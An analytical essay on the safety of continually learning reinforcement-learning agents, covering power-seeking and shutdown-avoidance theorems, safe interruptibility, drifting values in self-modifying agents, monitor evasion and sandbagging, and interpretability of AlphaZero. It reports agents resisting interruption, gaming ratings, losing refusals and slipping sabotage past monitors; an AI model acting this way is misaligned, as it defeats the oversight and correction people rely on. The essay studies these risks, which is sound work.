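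When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, and a robot stuck at the bottom of a staircase has 0. A remote control with eight buttons that all produce random static also gives 0, because the choice of button doesn't affect the picture, so empowerment avoids this version of the noisy TV problem. But a remote with eight working channels gives 3 bits, as much as the eight rooms.

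There is some evidence that empowerment tracks something people care about. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. These studies don't show how a machine rewarded for empowerment would behave. Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation, so designers have to approximate it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes.

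### Would any goal lead to power?

An agent may also seek control without any bonus for it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable agents would tend to seek resources and power because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". The can-collecting robot, for example, will collect no more cans if somebody switches it off for good, so if it plans ahead and predicts this, it will prefer to stay on. It can learn from experience that a dead battery carries a penalty of 3, but it would have to infer what being switched off for good means for its goal, because it never experiences that.

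Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. The lead author is the same Alex Turner who later argued that trained agents needn't pursue reward. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V*(s) is the best return available from state s under that function. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine rooms, its power is 0.9.

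The theorem then starts from any reward function and counts the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can end up in any of 1,000 places, one of which is "off", and all the rewards differ. "Off" has the highest reward in only one shuffle in 1,000, so in the other 999 a robot that maximizes average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. In general, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the shuffles favor avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues make the same point about Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

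The shutdown result assumes that the agent maximizes average reward, which is also the Alberta Plan's objective. Otherwise, the theorem's agent is unlike OaK. Its world has a finite number of states, and it sees that world completely and behaves optimally, whereas Sutton expects real agents never to come close to this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, so optimal behavior isn't essential. The original paper only conjectures that agents would gather resources at others' expense, and it says that nobody yet formally understands when one agent's pursuit of power takes power from others.

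The larger problem is that the theorem counts reward functions, and training doesn't pick them at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 5,000 states and there are 999 other places, about 83% of the shuffles send the agent to Dreamland. But adding pointless states surely wouldn't prevent power-seeking, since a robot rewarded for cans would find all 5,000 equally worthless. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do.

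But that reply also shows that the argument about the can-collecting robot doesn't depend on the theorem. The robot's reward function gives being off no value, so the direct argument from planning still applies. The remaining question is how far the robot would go. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He thinks capable AI systems could have similar scruples, and reports that GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumors to cure cancer faster, even when playing an imagined superintelligence. This is little reassurance about an agent that has learned only from a reward for cans, because it has no such scruples unless its reward or training gives it a value that competes with collecting cans.

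### Keeping options open as a means or an end

The 2014 empowerment paper says the idea was meant to unify drives such as accumulating money, staying healthy and leading a gang. These drives closely resemble instrumental goals, but an agent with an empowerment bonus is a misleading model of what any capable agent would do. According to the instrumental argument, an agent will keep its options open when they help with something else, whereas an empowerment bonus makes having options valuable in itself. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) explains that the measure counts potential actions "which are not then necessarily carried out".

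Suppose all the cans in a building turn up in 50 rooms that the robot can already enter, and a master key would let it enter 1,000. Fetching the key takes 200 steps, during which the robot would otherwise collect 20 cans at its usual rate of 0.1 per step. A robot rewarded only for cans therefore has no reason to fetch the key. If the designer adds 0.01 of reward per step for each bit of empowerment, the key adds log₂(1000/50), or about 4.3 bits, and therefore 0.043 of reward per step. This makes up for the lost cans after about 460 steps, and the robot keeps getting the extra reward after that even if it never uses the key.

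Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents in general. A designer who adds this bonus therefore makes a stronger claim true, but only of agents that have the bonus. Sutton's OaK uses temporary subtasks instead, so it avoids this particular problem.

### Rewarding the agent for a person's options

An agent can also be rewarded for a person's empowerment instead of its own. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) adds a measure of the person's control over the environment to an assistant's ordinary reward, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. For example, it clears someone's path instead of carrying them to a destination. In tests with real users, the method helped, but it didn't do better than an assistant that already knew the goal.

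*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect such help. Over a long enough horizon, raising a person's empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward they can get. But the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states of the world, much as Turner's theorem gives equal weight to all shuffles of a reward, while real people care about a few things and ignore most others.

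*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximizing a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach their goal. The person has one of four goals, and a robot decides which of two interfaces will work for the next three steps. The first lets the person reach any of the goals and allows 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.7 bits of empowerment. The second blocks every goal but lets the person flip seven useless switches. With eight choices at each step, counting "do nothing", it allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore chooses the second interface.

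Even though their simulations left out such traps, the measure wasn't very reliable. Across 1,000 random environments, the rank correlation between a person's empowerment and a score based on how likely they were to reach their goals averaged 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the environments tested.

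They prefer to measure the probability that the person would reach each goal on a list, though they don't claim that this is a safe objective on its own. Somebody has to write the list, and a robot may be able to game the choice of goals on it. The measure also depends on how accurately the robot models the way the person would pursue each goal.

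## Keeping an agent aligned while it goes on learning

Suppose the makers of the can-collecting robot avoid every failure described so far. In its last test before release, the robot leaves the bin's lever alone and doesn't block any fire doors. If the makers then freeze its weights, the buyer gets the robot that passed the test, though it may still meet situations the test didn't cover. If the robot keeps learning, its weights keep changing, so after the first day it is no longer the same robot that was tested.

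In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that leading developers concentrate on finding and fixing a model's dangers before release. Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to weaken this approach. A safe model could drift into unsafe behavior if malicious users feed it bad data, or if new learning erases its safety training.

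The tester also has to test many systems instead of one. Javed said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that different copies of Oak Lab's agent would learn different things, because each would have its own experiences. If one robot in 1,000 has picked up a dangerous habit, an inspector who tests 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the big world hypothesis is right, no AI overseer could fully predict an agent as complex as itself, although it might still recognize bad behavior.

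Nobody has run an RL-first agent long enough to see whether its behavior goes bad. The closest evidence comes from language-model agents that modify themselves, usually by rewriting their own notes, instructions and tools.

### Values that drift

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists as a core risk that an agent's goals and values may move away from what people intended. This could happen to an RL-first agent even if its reward never changed. A robot rewarded for collecting cans might learn that people at lunch tables leave cans behind, then that they leave sooner when it hovers beside them. Both lessons are correct and help it earn reward, but after a few months the robot might be driving people out of the cafeteria.

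But a tester can't simply insist that an agent's behavior stay the same. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives changing goals as one reason many agents should keep learning after release. Owners change their priorities, and governments change safety rules. A robot that couldn't adjust to a new fire regulation would also be unsafe.

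*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary use can change an agent for the worse. Three language models each acted as a personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to 89 files including email, appointments and health records. The assistant first did a series of ordinary tasks, got feedback on whether it had succeeded, and could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched off the rewriting and set new tasks in which a habit that had helped earlier could do harm. They gave the same tasks to a copy of the assistant that had never rewritten anything. In one case, an assistant had written a tool that hid sensitive details only if asked to.

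The assistants that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 44%, and the twins failed none. The zero means little, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the twin handled safely and the changed assistant didn't. Across every version of the tasks they tried during the search, which is a fairer comparison, the changed assistants failed 32% of the time and the twins 24%. Even this gap may be too large, since the researchers were looking for tasks that the changed assistant would fail.

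The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to RL-first agents, but the mechanism should, because it requires only that an agent get feedback on its success and keep what it learns. Das and colleagues could read the rule that caused a failure because their assistants wrote it in English, but in an OaK agent the same rule would be spread over many weights.

### Overwritten safety training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied something closer to continual learning in Sutton's sense, because some of their models changed their own weights. In one method, a model invents programming problems and trains itself by solving them. Every model they tested gave more harmful answers after this training, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. In two small models tested every ten steps over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Another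 model learned to operate a computer by practicing on its own failures, and it stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Freezing the weights didn't prevent the problem. A programming agent summarized what it had learned from three rounds of fixing software bugs and then consulted those notes. With the notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organize an agent's work and settled on having the agent make three attempts and choose among them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the agent tended to choose the most detailed answer, even if it was the most harmful.

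These figures apply less well to an RL-first agent than the SEABench mechanism does. Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has acquired a large store of knowledge, some of it harmful. An RL-first agent would have no such refusal training to lose. It would learn caution from the penalties it experienced, and it could forget the serious ones because it would rarely experience them.

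Suppose the robot got a large penalty in training for entering the server room with wet wheels, and then its wheels stay dry for a year. Continual backpropagation replaces the units that have recently contributed least, so a unit that detects wet wheels would be an obvious candidate. IDBD, which gives each weight its own step size, would protect the lesson better, because an input of zero leaves its weight unchanged. Designers who combined the two methods, as Sutton hopes to, would have to identify the rarely used safety units and exempt them from replacement.

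### Abilities that appear after the last test

Although their weights never changed, the SEABench assistants also became more capable after release, completing 47% of the later tasks compared with 36% for the twins. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that agents that modify themselves may gain abilities their designers didn't plan for. A test for dangerous abilities would then be out of date even though no one had released a new model.

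Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows how quickly this could happen. According to Behdin and colleagues, it handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a model and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each version therefore answers roughly 25 to 33 million requests. By the time a week-long safety evaluation finished, the model it tested would be about 100 versions out of date. That delay would matter for an agent that ran a laboratory, though it matters little for Tab, which can only suggest code.

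An agent might also learn to recognize a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the rate at which OpenAI's model o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during RL meant to improve its abilities. A language model can draw on the great deal it has read about AI evaluations, but an agent trained without text would have to learn the signs of a test from experience. The robot could do so if, for example, it lost reward for taking shortcuts only when a person with a tablet was in the room.

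### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases and the ratings customers gave. Its safety, which they tested every ten rounds, was steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The records showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

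In a larger experiment, seven leading models received handwritten memories for 40 cases. On average, they chose what had earned good ratings in the past at the expense of the user or the business about 72% of the time, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent, whose memory suggested that reassurance had worked before, told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Handwritten memories can be made as misleading as the writer likes, so the 72% is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice.

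This mechanism carries over best, because learning from ratings is RL. A small step size offers some protection against fake ratings. Suppose the agent values an honest answer at 5 and a refund at 2, and each refund then earns a rating of 10. With a step size of 0.1, the first rating raises the refund's estimated value to 2.8, and the refund overtakes the honest answer after five. An attacker would need five fake customers instead of one, but that is not much harder. If copies of the agent pooled their learning, the change would also affect customers the attacker had never met.

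### Can a learner be indifferent to being stopped?

People need to stop an agent when they find that it has gone wrong. The last section explained why an agent that plans may avoid being switched off. An agent that keeps learning could also learn from each interruption to avoid further ones, even if it had no concept of a switch.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for bringing one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Bringing in boxes therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner only meant to keep it dry and still wanted it to bring in boxes.

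Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior instead of an event in the world. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a fixed rule such as "stop" or "return to the dock". The agent should then learn to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it learns. Let Q(S, A) be the return the agent expects from taking action A in state S. Two standard methods update it as follows:

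Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ × (highest Q available in S′) − Q(S, A)]

Sarsa: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ × Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Here A′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the can-collecting robot can enter a corridor where its best action is worth 10. Half the time, an operator presses the button there and the robot returns to the dock, which is worth 5. Entering the corridor brings no reward in itself, and γ is 0.8.

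| Method | Value of entering the corridor |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Sarsa | half of 0.8 × 10 plus half of 0.8 × 5 = 6 |

If a detour around the operator is worth 7, the Sarsa robot takes it and the Q-learning robot doesn't. Q-learning updates using the value of the best next action, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, including any the operator forces. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action A′ in the update with one that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

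"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa end up behaving optimally despite interruptions, and that even an idealized agent able to learn any deterministic computable world can have a weaker form of this property. These results show that a reward-maximizer needn't learn to resist its operators. But the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. They also assume step sizes that shrink over time, whereas a continual learner has to keep some of them large enough to follow changes.

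The button also can't work every time at first. If people always stopped a robot at the same doorway, it would never learn what lies beyond it, so in the theorem the chance that the button works starts lower and rises toward certainty. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can be made safe in this way, including methods that search directly for a good policy. Policy gradients, which Cursor uses for Tab, are one such method. The two researchers also leave open how to handle scheduled stops, since an agent that expects no interruption won't put its cans away before the nightly shutdown.

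Planning makes the result harder to apply to OaK. The robot's model of "go down the corridor" predicts where the robot will end up, so it would learn that the trip often ends at the dock. The planner would then choose the detour. The designers could delete interrupted trips from the model's experience, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that deletion is likely to introduce its own bias. If operators mostly step in when the robot is about to hit somebody, a model trained only on the remaining trips would underestimate the danger of the corridor.

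### The case for letting agents learn

Silver and Sutton think learning from experience also has safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic, whereas a fixed system may not notice that its world has changed. The agent could also recognize that it is causing people concern or distress and change its behavior. People could correct a bad reward function step by step, by the method described earlier. And because physical experiments such as drug trials take time, they may limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

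Adapting does help. Keen's frozen policies did worse on a second robot of the same design, and a frozen safety habit could too. Whether the claim about distress holds depends on the reward. If complaints lower the robot's reward, it has a reason to stop bothering people, but also to avoid those who complain.

The time limit holds only for some kinds of learning. A thousand robots collect almost three years of experience in a day, so a fleet could learn to open doors very quickly, but running more drug trials at once doesn't shorten a trial that lasts a year. Programming and mathematics have no such delay, and AI research consists largely of programming. Silver and Sutton say only that physical experience "may" provide a brake. They also concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder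 to interpret. Both points weaken their argument about correcting the reward, because people have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it.

### Children and successors

Sutton doubts that control is the right aim. In an interview with IBM, he compared AI systems to children, whom parents guide and teach but who eventually become independent. Children pick up kindness, fairness and cooperation from the people who raise them, and he expects AI can too. He warned that people who treat AI as an adversary may give it every reason to resist them.

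The comparison with raising children assumes a learner that responds to upbringing. Children are born caring about other people's approval, but a robot rewarded only for collecting cans could watch many acts of kindness and learn only how they affect the supply of cans. Adding people's approval to the reward would bring back the risk that the robot forces or fakes it. Parents also control small children closely and allow them more freedom as they show good judgment, so the comparison supports testing an agent regularly rather than giving up control of it.

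In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton went further and argued that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He reasoned that no single authority acts for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see such successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

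Patel largely accepted the four premises, but he replied that succession covers a wide range of futures and that people should try to give AI good values. That seems right, because the premises are about what will happen, and someone who believes all of them could still conclude that people should use the time they have to influence the outcome. The fourth premise is also a good reason to be careful about what such beings want. Cohen and Hutter predict that sufficiently advanced RL agents would probably be incompatible with human survival, in which case no one would be left to take pride in the succession. On the podcast, Sutton denied that success at Oak Lab would make people irrelevant and said the world would become more interesting for them. He may be right, but the succession argument gives no reason to expect it.

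### Retesting, reference copies and limits on change

Regular retesting is the obvious safeguard, but how well it works depends on how often it is done. With tests every 50 rounds, the service agent would have passed at round 50, and its problem would have gone unnoticed until round 100. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), which covers AI models that control robots, calls exhaustive retesting after updates impractical because a robot can encounter too many different inputs. It recommends smaller sets of tests that efficiently detect changes in behavior, along with monitoring data from whole fleets.

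Testers can compare a learning agent with a frozen copy of the version they approved, as Das and colleagues did with their unchanged twins. Lyft did something similar in 2021 when it introduced an RL system that matches drivers with riders and keeps learning from the results. Behdin and colleagues report that before the full launch, the company ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems in the same market. For a robot, the frozen copy could run alongside the learning agent and flag every decision it would have made differently. But if the two disagreed on 1% of decisions, at 30 decisions per second, people would have 1,080 disagreements to review every hour. After a year, the learning agent's decision would probably be the better one in most of them.

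Designers can also build the comparison into the learning itself. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes an objective for language models that, without an optional memory term, comes to

loss = (failure to satisfy current preferences) + λ × (distance from earlier approved behavior)

Suppose a lesson would reduce the first term by 3 and move the agent 2 units away from its approved behavior. With λ = 1 the agent learns it, and with λ = 2 it doesn't. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the lesson is a refund habit or a new fire regulation, so a λ large enough to block one may block the other.

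Another approach is to control which experiences an agent learns from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) starts from a limit on how far a model's safety may decline. Measuring safety throughout training takes a lot of computation, so the method filters out the training examples that cause the most decline. This suits a developer who can look through a dataset in advance. A robot that learns continuously would have to decide immediately whether to learn from each experience, and an experience that changes it a lot, such as its first fall down a staircase, may be the one it most needs to learn from.

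Repairing the damage afterward has worked only partly. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Telling the programming agent to treat its notes as reference material instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% before it had any notes.

Das and colleagues had more success with a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before it acts. On one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool caused harm. An RL-first agent that plans in concepts of its own might not produce reasoning a monitor could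 read.

Keen's reflex, the fixed code that protects the joystick motors, avoids most of these difficulties because it works whatever goals the agent has developed. But it only works for dangers that a designer can define in advance with a simple measurement, such as a motor drawing too much current. It wouldn't cover a robot driving people out of the cafeteria, for example.

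## What changes when an agent has not learned from human text

If a language model controlled the can-collecting robot, the designer might not have to foresee the trouble in the cafeteria. The model's training text would include many descriptions of people eating lunch, and from these it could infer that they don't want a robot hovering beside them. An agent trained solely on its own experience would learn only that hovering brings in cans.

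Some argue that language models are the safer place to start because they absorb human concepts and norms from text, take instructions in words, and do some of their reasoning in text that people can read.

### Norms and instructions

OpenAI has published some evidence that text can teach norms. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvements began with the mixture of text used in pre-training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, the company's programming agent, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also changed how it grades the model during RL, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the text. A developer who uses no human text can't improve a model's alignment by changing the text it learns from.

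A model that learns from human text acquires the concept of a norm, which a developer can then refer to in training or in an instruction. Knowing the norm doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The model also picks up bad habits from text, including the flawed assumptions that Silver and Sutton warn about.

Instructions matter most for rare events. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to keep off the stairs whenever the fire alarm rings. One sentence is enough to tell a language model this, but an agent that learns only from reward has to experience alarms. If there is one alarm a year and the agent's step size is 0.1, its estimate moves only 41% of the way to the right value in five years. The owner could stage alarms, but this kind of training only covers dangers that somebody has thought of.

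An agent that doesn't understand words isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails that a language model may then obey. OpenAI says that Astra resists these attacks much better than Sol did.

### How much of the reasoning can people read?

Language models working on hard problems write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a person or another program can check. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's coverage of Astra's release.

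OpenAI's tests of Astra support the second half of that judgment. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Its monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's across most output lengths, according to the model card as quoted by The Stack.

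These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The longer-term worry is how developers build the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the computation can happen outside the text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit,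 urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Language-model companies can therefore lose the advantage of readable reasoning, and they may be losing it now. An agent built to the OaK design would never have readable reasoning, because no part of the design turns its plans into sentences. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and suggest symbolic or continuous computation instead. If language-model developers move the same way, the two kinds of AI will differ more in their grasp of norms and instructions than in how readable their reasoning is.

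### What an agent without text would lack

Suppose the robot runs over somebody's foot. OaK keeps only useful features, so if the accident doesn't reduce the robot's reward, OaK would soon replace a feature for "person in pain" with a more useful one. If people switch the robot off for ten minutes after such accidents, the useful feature is "person reaching for the switch". Someone who is hurt and can't reach the switch wouldn't activate that feature. The agent could predict people very well and still have nothing that represents harm.

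People couldn't explain a correction to an agent that shared no language with them. The agent could infer from a negative reward that something went wrong, but not which of the many things it did in the last minute was at fault.

An agent that has not learned from human text would also have no record of what people prefer. Suppose the agent is a robot that works in one building, and a user rates it from one to five stars ten times a day for a year. Each rating carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the 3,650 ratings add up to about a kilobyte, which is less than a page of text. The robot can learn much more by watching what people do, but in one building it won't see most of the disasters that people have written about so that others can avoid them.

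### Could it learn these things later?

Ineffable Intelligence's investors expect its agent to rediscover language by itself. Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues wrote *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence* for EQT Ventures, one of those investors. They take evolution as their model because it had no existing intelligence to imitate.

Evolution produced language and morals in animals that depended on one another. Simulated agents might also invent signals if cooperation increased their reward. Two robots that share a dock could settle on one beep for "dock occupied" and another for "cans here". They would have no use for a word meaning "rude" or "grief". A language invented this way would describe the agents' world rather than ours, and people would still have to translate it.

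An agent could instead learn a human language by living among people or by reading. A capable one would probably learn the concept of harm too, because it helps to predict what people do. But the order in which it learns concepts and goals may matter. A language model has human concepts before RL gives it anything like a goal, so training can attach the goal to one of those concepts. An agent that starts from nothing forms its goals first and later learns about harm to people as one more fact to use in planning. Cohen and colleagues make a similar exception in their argument about reward tampering, for agents that start out biased toward the intended goal.

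This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it on a small scale. They could train one copy of an agent on human text before it learns to collect cans and another copy on the same text afterward, then compare how each behaves when blocking someone's path would increase its reward.

### Human concepts in a chess program

If an agent can't explain itself, people will have to examine its network directly. The best evidence on whether they can comes from AlphaZero's chess network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside it.

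Programmers have already turned many chess concepts into formulas. The researchers took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more. These ranged from "this side has both its bishops" to Stockfish's verdict on the whole position. The researchers calculated each concept's value for up to 100,000 positions from human games and then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the value from AlphaZero's network:

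estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, or outputs, of the units in one layer. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero, and leaves AlphaZero's own weights alone. The researchers then scored most probes on 30,000 new positions:

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a useless one scores 0. The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many points in training, with the raw board and an untrained network as baselines.

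McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a network that had never seen a human game. Most of these became much easier to predict from the network after about 32,000 of its million training steps. One was whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, which requires looking ahead. The values AlphaZero placed on the pieces also settled close to those beginners learn. An earlier version of the paper (2021) reported that a probe of the network predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75, which means its typical error was less than half that of guessing the average.

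A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, hardly showed up. The researchers also searched for patterns without using human labels, and they couldn't explain most of what they found in the later layers.

The most worrying result for anyone hoping to supervise a powerful agent by probing its network involves Stockfish's formula for threats. Linear probes of AlphaZero's network matched the formula better as training began, then worse as AlphaZero grew stronger, even though the researchers fitted a new probe each time. AlphaZero may have come to judge threats differently, or it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe misses.

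Training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86–89%. Findings about an agent from one run may therefore not hold for an agent from another.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas that people didn't have. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers compared the line it chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They searched for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them:

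find the smallest v for which v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for the activations along a rejected line. "Smallest" means the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries of v at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each candidate idea to an earlier version of the network, which agreed with AlphaZero on less than 20% of the relevant positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest, because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did, leaving less than 1.8% of the original candidates.

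Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked through four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

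| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but four people is a tiny sample, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have partly primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think such strong players are less susceptible to this.

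In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. The advance weakens the defenses around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the calculations. The method does not put the concepts into words, and even the researchers had trouble defining them exactly. Supervisors who learned this way might get better at predicting an agent's choices without being able to state a rule that others could check.

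### Why chess flatters the method

Anyone who plays enough chess learns that a queen is worth more than a pawn, because the rules make it so. But the physics of an office doesn't make politeness valuable to a can-collecting robot. The researchers could also draw on centuries of chess theory and ready-made formulas, but nobody has a formula for harm.

They also knew AlphaZero's goal. Both studies examined what it had learned about the board, whereas people supervising a general agent would most need to know what it is trying to achieve. The 2023 version of the grandmaster study includes a harmless example of a human preference that AlphaZero lacks. Human players who are ahead often simplify the position to win quickly and safely. AlphaZero sometimes takes longer to win because its training never rewarded speed.

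Finally, the grandmasters studied a network that had stopped changing. An OaK agent would keep creating and deleting features, so a direction that represented a particular plan might represent nothing a few months later.

### Knowledge the agent would be safer without

An agent that has not learned from human text would also lack some dangerous knowledge, at least at first. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Much of that ability presumably started with text about programming and past attacks. An agent trained in a simulated world of doors and blocks would begin without that knowledge. It couldn't help someone make a pathogen, because it would know nothing about pathogens, and it couldn't persuade people of anything.

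This protection would probably fail first for hacking. A computer responds instantly and exactly, so an agent can practice on one as AlphaZero practiced chess, and might find attacks that no person has thought of. Such practice would need only the direct access to computers that Silver and Sutton want for their agents.

Persuasion requires a language and people to talk to. An agent that had both could learn to persuade quickly. If it held a million conversations a day and its reward depended on their outcomes, it would get as much practice in one day as a canvasser who spoke to 50 people a day would get in 80 working years.

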